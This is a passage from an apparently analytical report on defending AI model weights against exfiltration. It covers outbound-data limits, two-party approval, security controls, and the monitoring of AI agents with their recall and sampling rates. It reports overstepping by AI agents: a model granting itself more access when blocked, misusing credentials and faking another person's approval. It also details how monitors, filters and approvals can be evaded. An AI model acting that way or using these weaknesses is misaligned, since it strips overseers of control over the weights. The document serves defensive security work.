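On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the paper's method reduced the data a thief could get out to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, which slows theft by a factor of more than 200. If a service sends out about 1 TB a day, copying a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper reports the false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1 percent in the abstract and 0.01 percent in the list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, a service handling a million tokens a second would raise up to 10,000 false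 flags a second at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

Rinberg and colleagues also distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft finishes before people can intervene, an intermediate one takes days or weeks, and a slow one takes so long that the model may have lost its value by the end. With output checking, a thief must either move quickly and probably get caught, or move slowly enough to blend in. The researchers see their method as a way to get from SL3 to SL4 on RAND's scale of security levels.

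#### Adding up weak evidence

A developer still has to decide when a run of small mismatches justifies an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of normal responses, depending on the model, so an alarm for every mismatch would be useless. A stricter rule for single tokens, based on the earlier paper, did little better, eventually raising an alarm on nearly every stream of 250 normal responses.

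Their solution is a running score that starts at 1. After each response, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + *λ* × (*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the response contains a suspicious kind of mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The value *q* is a cautious estimate of how often innocent responses contain one, and *λ* sets the response's weight.

For example, let *q* be 0.1 and *λ* be 5. A suspicious response multiplies the score by 5.5, and a clean one halves it. If 10 percent of innocent responses look suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so innocent traffic doesn't raise the score on average. Four suspicious responses in a row would raise the score from 1 to about 915.

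The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. A standard mathematical result guarantees that innocent traffic has at most a 1-in-200 chance of reaching that score, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5 percent for errors in estimating *q* brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1 percent. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for what counts as suspicious.

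The monitor was tested on four open models. Against an intruder who didn't know the seed, it caught every simulated theft, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. It raised no false alarms. Against an intruder who knew the seed, it reliably caught the faster leaks on some models but caught almost nothing within 250 responses on others.

The leaks it missed carried at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, the assumed service would need about 17 years to leak 2 TB, even if the intruder controlled every answer. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore think limiting leaks to such rates could slow the theft of weights enough, but would not protect small secrets such as a password.

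The false-alarm guarantee holds only while the model, the serving software and the mix of prompts stay as they were when the researchers measured normal behavior. At a commercial developer all three change often, so it would have to keep repeating the measurement. The figures also may not apply to a frontier model. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and the amount of normal variation had no simple relationship to model size.

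Output checking also covers only one route. It detects a server that departs from what the model would have written, but as Rinberg and colleagues note, it offers no defense if the model reveals its weights as intended behavior. Nor would it detect an agent that uses its permissions to send a file over another connection, where the bandwidth limit matters more. An Anthropic employee co-wrote both papers, but the notable controls in the company's February and April reports don't include output checking. A report should not count it as a control until the developer has it running.

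### Choosing the limit

A developer has to decide whether to limit the rate of outbound data, the total, or both. A connection limited to 10 Mbit/s can still carry 108 gigabytes (GB) a day, or more than 3 TB a month. With a budget of 200 GB a month, copying 2 TB would take ten months. But without a rate limit, a thief on a 1 Gbit/s line could use up the month's budget in less than half an hour. Using both limits addresses fast and slow theft, and a running total for each model keeps the evidence from earlier months when the budget resets.

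Developers also have to choose whether the limit applies to each job, each server or the whole site. If a hundred jobs may each send 10 Mbit/s, together they may send 1 Gbit/s, which cuts the time to copy 2 TB from 18.5 days to 4.4 hours. Rinberg and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. A limit on the whole site solves this, but it can miss a leak from a single job. A training job that should send nothing could send 3 Mbit/s, and at a site that normally sends 32 Mbit/s, the increase might look like ordinary variation in traffic.

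It makes sense to set a low limit for each job, based on what that job needs, within a firm limit for the whole site. Lucid Computing describes an intermediate limit for each "pod", a group of machines just large enough to run a model of a certain size. If several sites hold the same weights, someone also has to add up their traffic.

When traffic reaches the limit, the system can block it or alert someone. Blocking is safer for the weights, but a mistake may cut off paying customers. An alert is less disruptive but depends on a person reacting in time. On a 10 Gbit/s line, a 2 TB model could be copied out in 27 minutes, possibly before anyone read the alert. On a line with a hard limit of 10 Mbit/s, an attacker could copy out only about 108 GB, or 5 percent of the model, in a full day.

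The case for blocking is strong because an escape can't be undone. A sensible compromise is to block automatically on systems that should send out very little. For traffic to customers, the developer can set the hard limit somewhat above the normal peak and have alerts trigger well below that limit.

Some transfers will need an exception. For example, when a developer starts offering a model through a new cloud provider, it has to send the provider all of the model's weights, which is the kind of transfer the limit is meant to prevent. The exception should name the destination and the amount of data, and it should expire automatically. Someone other than the requester should approve it, for the same reason that Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights.

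AI agents should not be able to grant exceptions or change the limits. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access when something blocked its work, and a bandwidth limit is that kind of obstacle. Developers should review refused transfers as well as completed ones, because a refusal may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way around the limit.

### How the limits weaken over time

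Exceptions tend to accumulate. Each may be reasonable when someone approves it, but five forgotten exceptions of 200 Mbit/s raise a 10 Mbit/s limit to about 1 Gbit/s. The official limit stays the same, so one warning sign is a growing gap between it and the total rate the network actually permits. Another is exceptions that are no longer needed. In May 2025, Anthropic said it was working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls and to track how quickly it resolved them. It has not published the results. A count of exceptions in each risk report would show whether the problem was getting better.

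New data centers are a second weakness, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take it from the site with the loosest limit. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the 2025 critique of Anthropic's cloud partnerships, raised a similar concern about computing providers. A site that receives weights before anyone has measured its outbound limit is a sign of this weakness. A developer under pressure to bring new chips into use will be tempted to postpone the measurement.

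Measuring the limit means trying to send harmless data out and checking that the network stops it, since a diagram of the network may be wrong. A misconfiguration like the one behind the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 could leave a site's documented limit unenforced. Outsiders have little information about this. The Office of Rep. Casar has asked which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach, and apparently considers the answer incomplete.

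Finally, developers often shrink a model's weights by storing them at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run. A version that uses 4 bits per weight instead of 16 takes a quarter of the space, so at 10 Mbit/s, our assumed 2 TB model would take 4.6 days to copy instead of 18.5. A separate 200 GB model would take less than two days at that rate. Greenblatt also pointed out that companies often use their smaller models to produce far more text, so these models have both smaller weights and more legitimate traffic.

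Shrinking a model reduces the time needed to copy it out but doesn't change network traffic, so staff who monitor only traffic won't notice. A developer will notice only if it recalculates the copying time for the smallest dangerous version of each model it stores. If it cuts a model to a quarter of its size, it has to cut the limit on outbound data to a quarter as well to keep the copying time the same.

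## Requiring two people to approve access, and the controls around that rule

Two-party control requires a second authorized person to approve any access to the weights. This makes the weights harder to reach, both for an employee who decides to steal a model and for a criminal who takes over one employee's account. Limits on outbound data slow down a thief who has already reached the weights.

### How a request works

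Suppose an engineer needs to read a model's weights to find out why a new server is loading them incorrectly. Under the system that Anthropic described in May 2025, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The engineer signs in with a physical security key, a small device that plugs into the computer.
2. The engineer writes down why the access is necessary.
3. A second person reads the request and approves or refuses it. This happens at the time of the request, so an approval from last month doesn't count.
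4. If the second person agrees, the engineer gets access for a limited period, after which it ends automatically.

Anthropic has not published how long the period lasts, who qualifies as an approver or what the system records about each request. It refers to the approver only as "a second party" or "a second employee", which could mean a manager, a teammate or someone in security.

An approver from the requester's own team knows whether the server really has a problem, but may be just as impatient to fix it. Someone in security is in less of a hurry, but may not be able to tell a good reason from one that only sounds good. An approver who reports to the requester is in a weak position to refuse. A sensible choice is someone who understands the work but has a different manager and no stake in the deadline.

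The record of a request should show who asked, who approved, which weights the request covered, when access began and ended, and what the requester did during that time. The last item is easy to neglect, but approval controls only entry. An engineer who honestly asked for access to investigate a loading error could still go on to copy the whole model. Investigating the error wouldn't obviously require a full copy, but only a record of the session would show the mismatch.

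Temporary access also makes monitoring easier. If 50 engineers have permanent access, the security team has to watch 50 accounts around the clock, or about 36,500 account-hours a month. If each engineer instead has access for two hours a month, the team has to watch only 100 account-hours, and any access outside those hours is suspicious.

### Where the rule comes from

The two-person rule is much older than AI. Some vaults open only with two keys held by two people. For nuclear weapons, the US military requires at least two authorized people to be present, each able to recognize a wrong action by the other.

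Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* recommends two-party control for advanced AI systems. The precedents it cites include vaults, along with review rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. Many of those rules exist mainly to catch mistakes and fraud, and food safety plans, for example, don't have to withstand a foreign intelligence service. Large technology companies are a closer precedent because, according to the post, they already used two-party approval against the most advanced attackers and against insiders. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it also said it had taken two-party authorization from other security-conscious organizations.

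The nuclear rule requires both people to stay, so it is stricter than Anthropic's published rule for weights, which lets the approver agree and then go back to other work. A developer could require both people to stay until the end of its rarest and most dangerous operations, such as sending a full set of weights to a new cloud provider.

In 2023, Anthropic wanted the two-person rule to cover every system used for developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, and wanted nobody to have persistent access to critical production systems. The company said it was implementing two-party controls, but progress seems to have been slow. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a security effort begun in April had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

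Standing access is permission that doesn't expire, so whoever controls an account with standing access to systems containing model weights can enter them without anyone's approval. Anthropic said it had reduced the number of these accounts, which suggests that some remain. Entering such a system may not be enough to read the weights, but it gets an attacker much closer. A risk report could usefully state how many of these accounts exist and how many belong to software.

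### How much a second approver helps

Suppose an attacker has a 2 percent chance of taking over any given employee's account in a year. If one account is enough to reach the weights, the risk from that account is 2 percent. If the attacker needs two particular accounts, and the two are independent, the risk is fifty times lower:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percent

But the attacker doesn't need the second account if its owner approves requests without checking them. If that happens one time in ten, the risk from careless approval is:

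0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent

This is five times the risk of losing both accounts, and it holds only if the attacker asks once. An attacker who makes five requests, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of careless approval, has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one through, which raises the yearly risk to about 0.8 percent. Approvers should therefore be able to see whether a colleague has already refused a similar request.

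The 0.04 percent figure also holds only if the two takeovers are independent, meaning that taking over the first account doesn't make the second easier to take over. This assumption deserves the closest examination because it can fail even when neither account looks weak. Suppose a quarter of the attacks that take over the first account also take over the second. Each account still has a 2 percent risk on its own, but the chance of losing both is now 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5 percent, which is more than twelve times the original figure.

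Two approvers at the same company may be vulnerable to the same attack or pressure. Teammates probably use the same laptop model and software, and they may receive the same fraudulent email. One administrator may be able to reset both logins. Both teammates may also report to a manager who wants the job finished by Friday. Choosing approvers from another team reduces some of these risks. Requiring two people to reset the login of anyone who can approve access makes it harder for one administrator to take over both accounts.

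A second approval reduces the risk less when more people can give it. The calculation so far concerns two particular accounts, but if 20 employees can all approve one another's requests, an attacker can use any two of their accounts. With the same 2 percent risk per account, the chance that at least two of the 20 are compromised in a year is about 6 percent. The chance that at least one is compromised is 33 percent, so the second approval reduces the risk by a factor of five or six instead of fifty.

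With only five eligible employees, the chance that an attacker gets at least two of their accounts falls to about 0.4 percent. These figures are somewhat too high, since the company might recover the first account before the attacker gets the second. Keeping the group small still helps a lot. Removing standing access does too, because a single account that needs no approval brings back the 2 percent risk that the rule was supposed to eliminate.

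### When approval becomes routine

The one-in-ten figure is invented, and Anthropic has published no data on how carefully its staff review requests for weights. The best public evidence comes from a different kind of approval. Claude Code usually has to ask its user before running a command that the user has not already allowed.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that this review appeared weak, and that even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the user's request could get past it. The company thought users had probably become less cautious because almost none of these reviews turn up anything malicious. A majority of users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically, so nobody reviewed them before they took effect, though employees still often skimmed or read what the tool produced.

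This doesn't show that Anthropic's staff approve access to weights carelessly. Requests for weights are presumably much rarer than commands from a coding agent. The approver is judging a colleague's request, whereas a Claude Code user is trying to finish a task, and each refusal delays it. Someone who approves harmless commands without reading them may still think carefully before giving a colleague access to the company's most valuable model.

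But the cause Anthropic identified applies to weights too. Nearly every request will be honest, and an approver could spend a career without seeing a malicious one. Refusing a request immediately delays the work and may annoy a colleague, while approving one carelessly usually has no consequences.

A second case shows that specialist reviewers can make similar mistakes. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag training environments (the tasks a model practices on) that might reward cheating, and people then check each warning. In August, Anthropic said that reviewers had sometimes dismissed such warnings as false positives, leaving flawed environments in training too long. These reviewers had a specific warning to assess, which someone approving access to weights usually won't have. They may also have been overloaded, since by spring the company was producing environments faster than it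 could vet them.

Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The equivalent for weights would be a short list of acceptable reasons for access, and any other request would go to the security team.

A developer can also test its approvers by planting false requests that they should refuse. If they refuse all 30 planted requests, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that they would approve fewer than one in ten. The developer would need about 300 refusals in a row to show that they would approve fewer than one in a hundred. At a company with few genuine requests, the planted ones would soon outnumber them, and staff would realize they were being tested. A developer can therefore use planted requests to detect serious carelessness, but probably not to show that approvers are nearly perfect.

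Short access periods can make approvers' fatigue worse. If 30 engineers need access throughout an eight-hour day, day-long permissions require 30 approvals, while hour-long permissions require 240. Anthropic's hourly re-authentication may avoid this problem, because the published description says the same person must sign in again and doesn't mention a new approval. If no new approval is needed, re-authentication limits how long a stolen session is useful without adding to approvers' work.

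Reducing the need for access is better still. If the engineer with the faulty server had a tool that compared the loaded weights with the originals and reported any difference, the engineer would have no reason to read the weights. Each such tool leaves approvers with fewer requests, and the remaining ones are more likely to be unusual enough to deserve a careful look.

### When an AI agent makes the request

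Two-party control assumes that two accounts belong to two people who make their own decisions. An agent working with an employee's permissions can submit a request the employee never thought of making. Because the request arrives under the employee's name, the approver may believe that a trusted colleague wrote it.

An agent can't plug in a physical key, but the employee may already have done so to start the session in which the agent is working. The key then shows only that a person was present at sign-in.

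A written reason is also weaker evidence when a model writes it. Models are good at producing plausible explanations, and the February finding was that people reviewed commands poorly when the commands looked relevant. Even without deception, a model working on a difficult task might explain that copying the weights is the quickest solution, and a busy approver might agree.

There is some evidence that models misuse credentials and approvals. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes used login credentials in ways the user had not intended, though very rarely, and that it took security-sensitive actions of this general kind slightly more often than Opus 4.5. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent running without the normal safeguards faked someone else's approval, which is the behavior two-party control has to prevent.

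Anthropic barred Mythos Preview from managing access controls, but that rule doesn't stop a model from requesting access or persuading an employee to request it. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that it occasionally gave the model "relatively sensitive internal access", which increased the risk of exposing sensitive data.

An approver may ask an AI assistant to summarize an access request that an AI agent wrote. If both are instances of the same model, they may share blind spots or a bad goal, so the summary is not an independent check. In May 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, which is reasonable for ordinary code. For access to weights, an AI reviewer could usefully refuse a request or raise an alarm, but it should not be able to grant approval or write the only description that the human reads.

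The simplest rule is that agents can't request access to weights. An agent would then have to persuade one person to request access and a second person to approve it. Some agents have jobs that involve weights, such as loading a model onto new servers. Engineers can give those agents a fixed routine that moves the files between approved machines and does nothing else, so the agents never need to read the weights.

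If a developer lets agents request access, each agent needs its own identity, so that the approver can see that the request comes from software and which employee is responsible for it. That employee should count as the first of the two people, and a different person should approve the request, using a separate key on a device the agent can't operate. The access system should fill in which weights the request covers, where they would go and for how long, instead of relying on the agent's description. Permission should end with the task and should not pass to sub-agents. If sub-agents run with their permission checks turned off, as they did in Anthropic's job-deletion incident, someone who approved the main agent's request would know little about what the sub-agents might do.

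Human approval also becomes impractical if there are too many requests. If 1,000 agents each ask for access once a week, and a proper review takes five minutes, the reviews take 83 hours a week, or about two full-time employees' hours. Anthropic said in August that its internal use of agents had grown to a scale that traditional approaches to access and monitoring "weren't built for". If the number of requests each approver receives were limited, the developer would at least have to notice when it no longer has enough people to read them.

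### Emergency access and forgotten copies

Organizations often need a way to reach important systems when no approver is available. If a service fails at three in the morning, an engineer may be allowed to act without approval and explain afterwards. RAND notes that such exceptions are common for code that normally requires several people's approval, and warns that alternative ways of getting access are often neglected and less secure than the main one.

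An emergency route that one person can use alone brings the risk in the earlier example back to 2 percent, however careful the approvers are. Attackers can also cause the emergency. RAND's discussion of isolated networks describes attackers who disrupt an important service in the hope that staff will bypass some defenses to restore it. A safer emergency route would alert several people immediately, expire quickly and give access only to the failed system. Most outages don't require anyone to read or copy weights, so the developer may be able to exclude the weights from the emergency route.

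Two-party control protects only the copies of the weights that it covers. The copies RAND lists include backups, files left over from training and copies that researchers meant to keep only briefly. Attackers obtained Uber's user data from backups in a less secure environment. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, as much as 19 copies of a 2-terabyte model, because an access token gave permission to more files than intended. Nobody had to approve requests to read the data. A developer therefore needs an inventory of every copy of its weights, including unfinished versions, before it can claim that two people must approve access to them.

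Requiring approval for logins does not stop someone who can physically remove a disk. This risk becomes more relevant as Anthropic builds more of its own data centers. In October, Anthropic added data center physical security to its safety roadmap, as part of a broader hardening effort due by July 2027.

### The other eight controls

Anthropic lists ten notable security controls. The eight besides two-party control and the limits on outbound data mostly make it harder for an attacker to get far enough to request access, or to get access without requesting it. In May 2025, Anthropic divided an attack into three phases: breaking in, gaining wider access, and finding and removing the target. The table lists the controls in roughly that order.

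The last column covers an agent already working in an employee's signed-in session. Anthropic has not published ratings of this kind, so the entries are inferences from its descriptions.

| Stage of theft | Control | What it does | Likely effect on an agent already inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Software allowlisting | Lets only approved programs run on employees' devices | Small, since the agent's tool is an approved program |
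| Breaking in | Hardware security keys | Make it much harder to steal a login through a fake website | Small, since the employee has already signed in |
| Breaking in | Device authorization | Lets only approved company devices sign in to systems containing weights | Small, if the agent is on such a device |
| Breaking in with stolen credentials | Network source policies | Reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations | Small inside the network, but stops outside use of stolen credentials |
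| Gaining wider access | Hourly re-authentication | Makes privileged cloud users prove their identity again every hour | Moderate, unless the employee keeps signing in |
| Gaining wider access | Network segmentation | Separates systems that differ in sensitivity | Potentially large, if the agent starts in a less sensitive area |
| Removing the weights | Cloud storage restrictions | Prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter | Potentially large |
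| All stages | Central logging | Collects security records and searches them for unusual activity | Helps staff notice an attempt, but doesn't block it |

Several of these controls deal with different parts of the same attack. Suppose a criminal sends an employee a link to a fake login page. The hardware key works only with the genuine site's address, so the fake page gets nothing useful. If the criminal instead steals the token that keeps the employee signed in, the network source policy should reject any attempt to use it from another network. If the criminal takes over the employee's laptop, neither control helps much, because the device and its location look legitimate. Software allowlisting is meant to prevent that takeover, but Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware".

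Hourly re-authentication also depends on other controls, and is much more useful alongside a low limit on outbound data. A thief who can copy the weights in 27 minutes needs to sign in only once, while one who needs 44 hours must sign in dozens of times. The time limit also has to interrupt transfers that are already running. Otherwise, the thief can start one before the hour is up and let it finish.

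Since April 2026, Anthropic has also begun requiring its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. This strengthens network segmentation, because an intruder who reaches the right part of the network still has to pass the identity check of the service there. It should also restrict agents, provided they can't use another service's identity.

The first four controls mainly keep outsiders out, so they reduce the risk of ordinary theft but add little to an argument about self-exfiltration by an agent that the developer has already let in. A risk report that lists all ten controls under self-exfiltration overstates the protection against it.

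Anyone who can change the controls can also get around them. For example, an administrator who could turn off the storage restrictions alone could bypass them without a second person's approval. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, cryptographic signatures showing who made them, and designated teams to own critical parts. Changes to the rules about who may approve access, and to the logs of those approvals, should be subject to the same controls as access to the weights.

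Anthropic has redacted part of what it wrote about the ten controls. In the February and April lists, only two-party control had a marked redaction. Anthropic's stated reason was public safety in February and the protection of intellectual property in April. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes six redacted caveats. Even if two of them concern two-party control and the limits on outbound data, at least four of the eight controls in the table now have one too. The increase may mean that the controls had more gaps, or only that Anthropic described them more fully. A reviewer with the complete text should check whether any caveat exempts a cloud provider, a group of employees or the company's own agents, since one such exemption could matter more than the other nine controls.

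## Monitoring for attempts and responding to them

Access rules and bandwidth limits make the weights harder to take, but a developer also needs monitoring to detect when an agent is trying to take them, and people to act on what the monitoring finds. Anthropic has published fairly specific figures on both, including how much of its agents' work it reviews and how often its monitors miss something in tests.

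### Four layers of monitoring

The least formal layer of monitoring is staff noticing that something is wrong. In April, Anthropic said that its staff knew Mythos Preview's usual mistakes, such as vulnerable code and overstated research results, and so had their own reasons to check its work. Outside users also report strange behavior through feedback buttons, emails and social media. Informal monitoring works well for catching bad research or broken code but less well for catching theft, because an agent could finish its assigned task perfectly and also copy a file that nobody asked it to touch.

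In the second layer, an AI model reviews records of what other AI agents have done. Anthropic does most of this review after the fact, an approach it calls offline monitoring.

The third is code review, in which a Claude model checks each proposed change to Anthropic's main codebase by comparing its stated purpose with its actual effects. If a supposed fix to a logging tool also opened a new network connection, the two wouldn't match. In February, Anthropic said this was mainly relevant to infrastructure code, because research code enters that codebase less consistently. But infrastructure code matters most for protecting the weights, since it presumably includes many of the rules that stop them from leaving.

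Finally, the security team monitors the company's servers and employees' devices, partly with vendors' products. Such tools typically record logins, running programs and network connections. The monitoring also includes alerts about unusual outbound traffic. These records and alerts can reveal a transfer of weights regardless of what the agent wrote about its reasons. As of February, the monitoring had detected no incident that could conceivably involve an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal. By the end of August, Anthropic had expanded it so that unexpected behavior on a machine "becomes visible as it happens".

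The security team's monitoring may be the most important layer against weight exfiltration, but the detailed test results in the February and April reports concern the AI review. Readers can therefore judge fairly well how often Anthropic would notice an agent behaving oddly, but they have almost no basis for judging how often it would notice a large file being transferred out.

### From first flag to response

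Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a training job is loading slowly. The agent decides the storage is at fault and, without being asked, starts copying a set of weights somewhere else.

In the system Anthropic described in April, a first monitor reads the agent's output, including the reasoning it wrote before acting, and flags the step. The flag triggers a second monitor, which also reads the prompts, so it can check whether the engineer wanted the copy. If the second monitor flags the step too, a filter checks it against common kinds of false alarm. Another tool then summarizes the long records that remain to highlight the most worrying actions. The results go to researchers in AI control, which studies how to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned. They read about 50 records a week and escalate any that need it.

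If a researcher finds the copy suspicious, staff report it on Anthropic's internal Slack and decide how much effort it deserves. They are more likely to assemble a team for a major problem, and less likely to investigate a rare failure that has no clear path to a serious incident. An investigation might lead them to undo the action, look for similar ones, patch the security or monitoring, and change how the company trains its models.

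This discretion is sensible for most odd behavior but risky for weights, because an interrupted copy could easily look like a rare failure that did no harm. A developer would do better to investigate every unexplained movement of weights and to decide the first steps in advance: stopping the agent, revoking its credentials, cutting the connection, preserving the logs and finding out where the data went. If some of it reached an outside server, someone has to contact the hosting provider quickly.

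Anthropic did not think Mythos Preview could do much to tamper with the response to an incident, because people do most of the investigating and talk partly in person. But many agents can read internal messages, so staff would be wise to discuss an ongoing incident through channels that agents can't see.

Looking for similar actions can mean searching a huge number of transcripts. After discovering the fourth of the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. That first pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. A search like this can find only actions that were logged. In April, Anthropic said it logged all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and most evaluations.

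The response may also involve people outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases much milder than weight exfiltration, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. If weights escaped, a developer would have more people to notify, and it should list them beforehand.

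Anthropic has not tested how well its investigations work. It expected them to catch blatant misalignment but perhaps not subtler kinds. A developer could test at least the speed of its response by having an agent send out a large dummy file and timing how long someone takes to stop the transfer.

### How much the monitors cover

In February, Anthropic ran its AI reviewer on at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands that agents produced for more than 90 percent of its employees. The other employees had opted out, for example because they were using Claude Code with customer data that needed stronger privacy protection than the monitor could provide.

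Actual coverage was higher than 10 percent, because the reviewer looked at every action in a task, not just the one that triggered the check. If an agent takes 20 actions and each has a 10 percent chance of triggering a check, the chance that the task is checked at least once is 88 percent. The reviewer raised about 10,000 flags a week. A researcher read summaries of the flags left after filtering, and about 20 full transcripts.

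By April, Anthropic had split the monitoring between two monitors with different sampling rates. The table shows the rates in the August report, as summarized in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. "Common agent tools" are the programs that most of Anthropic's internal agents run in.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent tools | Output only | All |
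| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Significant actions through common coding agents | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompts and output | 0.02%, not applied consistently |

These rates are almost the same as in April. The main change was that the second monitor ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the post, about half the text from agent tools reached that monitor at some point.

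For a task with 20 actions, a 25 percent monitoring rate gives a 99.7 percent chance that at least one action is checked. At 0.2 percent, the rate for the traffic in which the summer's cybersecurity incidents occurred, the chance is about 4 percent. On August 31, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models, so the table probably understates current coverage. Anthropic did not give the new rates.

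For weight exfiltration, the company-wide figures matter less than the rate for agents that can reach the weights or request access to them. There should be few such agents, so a developer could probably review everything they do. A risk report that gave this rate would be more useful than one that gave a table of averages.

### How accurate they are

The table gives the main results from February and April. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and SHADE-Arena is the evaluation with a secret side task.

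| Report | Monitor | Test | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | AI reviewer | 187 synthetic cases of subtle attacks | 91% |
| February | AI reviewer | 37 simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 100% |
| February | AI reviewer | 46 attacks from other outside researchers | 98% |
| February | AI reviewer | Real transcripts edited to include sabotage | 5 of 5 |
| April | Output only | Synthetic written reasoning about high-stakes actions | 72% |
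| April | Output only | SHADE-Arena, chosen for stealth | 96% |
| April | Prompts and output | SHADE-Arena, with written reasoning | 97% |
| April | Prompts and output | Synthetic dangerous or scheming behavior | 100% |
| April | Prompts and output | Real transcripts of reckless or risky behavior | 5 of 7 |
| April | Prompts and output | Attack strategies devised by a METR tester | 7.5 of 10 |

The last row counts strategies that mostly failed against the monitor. The figures for February and April aren't directly comparable because both the monitors and the tests changed.

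Most of these results are good, but the tests used easier cases than the one a developer should fear. Anthropic called February's tests an "early pilot evaluation", and in the 187 synthetic cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, simulated the results of the agent's actions. In April, the second monitor did worse on the seven real transcripts than on the synthetic ones. Real cases matter more, but seven are too few to conclude much.

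The METR tester spent three weeks looking for weaknesses, and the tester's best strategy got past the monitor almost every time. The average therefore doesn't show how badly the monitor performs in the worst case. Anthropic replied, in effect, that a model would first have to find such a strategy. When a model wrote the attacks, given varying amounts of detail about the tester's best strategy, the monitor resisted 14 of 15 groups of attacks. Anthropic also asked models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, and they failed to name the worst ones.

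That is a reasonable argument about Mythos Preview, but Anthropic acknowledged that the argument relies significantly on secrecy. Secrecy gives less protection against a model that has learned the details from someone else, and that protection may not last as models get better at finding flaws themselves.

#### Too many flags for people to read

In April, each monitor flagged about 1 percent of the traffic it read. At that rate, a monitor that reads a million harmless records and one harmful one will flag about 10,000 of the harmless records. Even if it also flags the harmful one, someone has to find it among those 10,000 false alarms.

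The later filters and summaries therefore largely determine what a person sees, and Anthropic has tested them much less than the monitors. The filter discards about 95 percent of the second monitor's flags, which in this example would still leave 500. To test this stage, Anthropic mixed five transcripts of simulated attacks into a day's traffic, and the system brought four of them to a researcher's attention. With only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 28 to 99 percent. If it is 80 percent, a person would see only about 78 percent of harmful cases, even with a monitor that has 97 percent recall.

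Anthropic also updated the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall, and it did not run an equivalent test for the first monitor's flags. This would be fairly easy to fix. A developer that planted ten test cases a week would have more than 500 results in a year, and would soon notice if a new filter started discarding real attacks.

### Why Anthropic expects more than one attempt

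A monitor that misses some misbehavior is more useful if a misaligned model misbehaves repeatedly. In April, Anthropic argued that if Mythos Preview ever attempted one of the sabotage pathways, it would probably do so more than once. The argument depends on the assumption that the model decides whether to take each good opportunity roughly independently of the others.

If there are *n* opportunities and the model takes each with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one attack is:

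*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

This is highest when *p* is 1/*n*, so that the model expects to attack once on average. The formula then becomes:

(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1)

With three opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is 44 percent. With ten it is 39 percent, and as the number grows it approaches 37 percent. So even a model that chose the ideal rate for attacking only once would usually fail to do so. The chance that it attacks either never or at least twice is about 63 percent. Anthropic thought a real model would do worse still, because it would be unlikely to choose its rate so precisely. (The footnote with this calculation has a misprint. It gives the formula above as the chance of attacking never or at least twice, when it should be 1 minus that formula. The 63 percent is correct.)

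However, the 63 percent combines the cases in which the model never attacks with those in which it attacks at least twice, which are about 37 and 26 percent of the total at the ideal rate and with many opportunities. When the model attacks at all, it attacks just once 58 percent of the time, so the calculation doesn't support the claim that a model which attacks once will probably attack again.

That claim holds only for a model that is more inclined to attack. Given many opportunities, a model that attacks once has a better than even chance of attacking again only if it would make more than about 1.26 attacks on average. At an average of three, a model that attacks at all does so more than once 84 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent at an average of 0.1. A model that attacks so rarely poses less risk even without monitoring, but monitoring also adds less protection than the argument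 suggests.

Decisions may not be independent either. Anthropic made an exception for attacks in which the first success changes the model's weights or prompts to discourage later attacks. Responding to the August version of the argument, thezvi questions whether a truly dangerous attempt would stand out from the misbehavior Anthropic already detects and tolerates. This is a particular concern for self-exfiltration by a reckless model, since an early attempt might look like another case of an agent working around an obstacle.

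### Why exfiltration needs controls that block

The argument that repeated attempts are likely to be caught, where it holds, is most useful for harm that staff can undo. If a model tampers with two experiments and the monitor has an 80 percent chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one is 96 percent. Once staff know what to look for, they can find any attempt the monitor missed and rerun both experiments.

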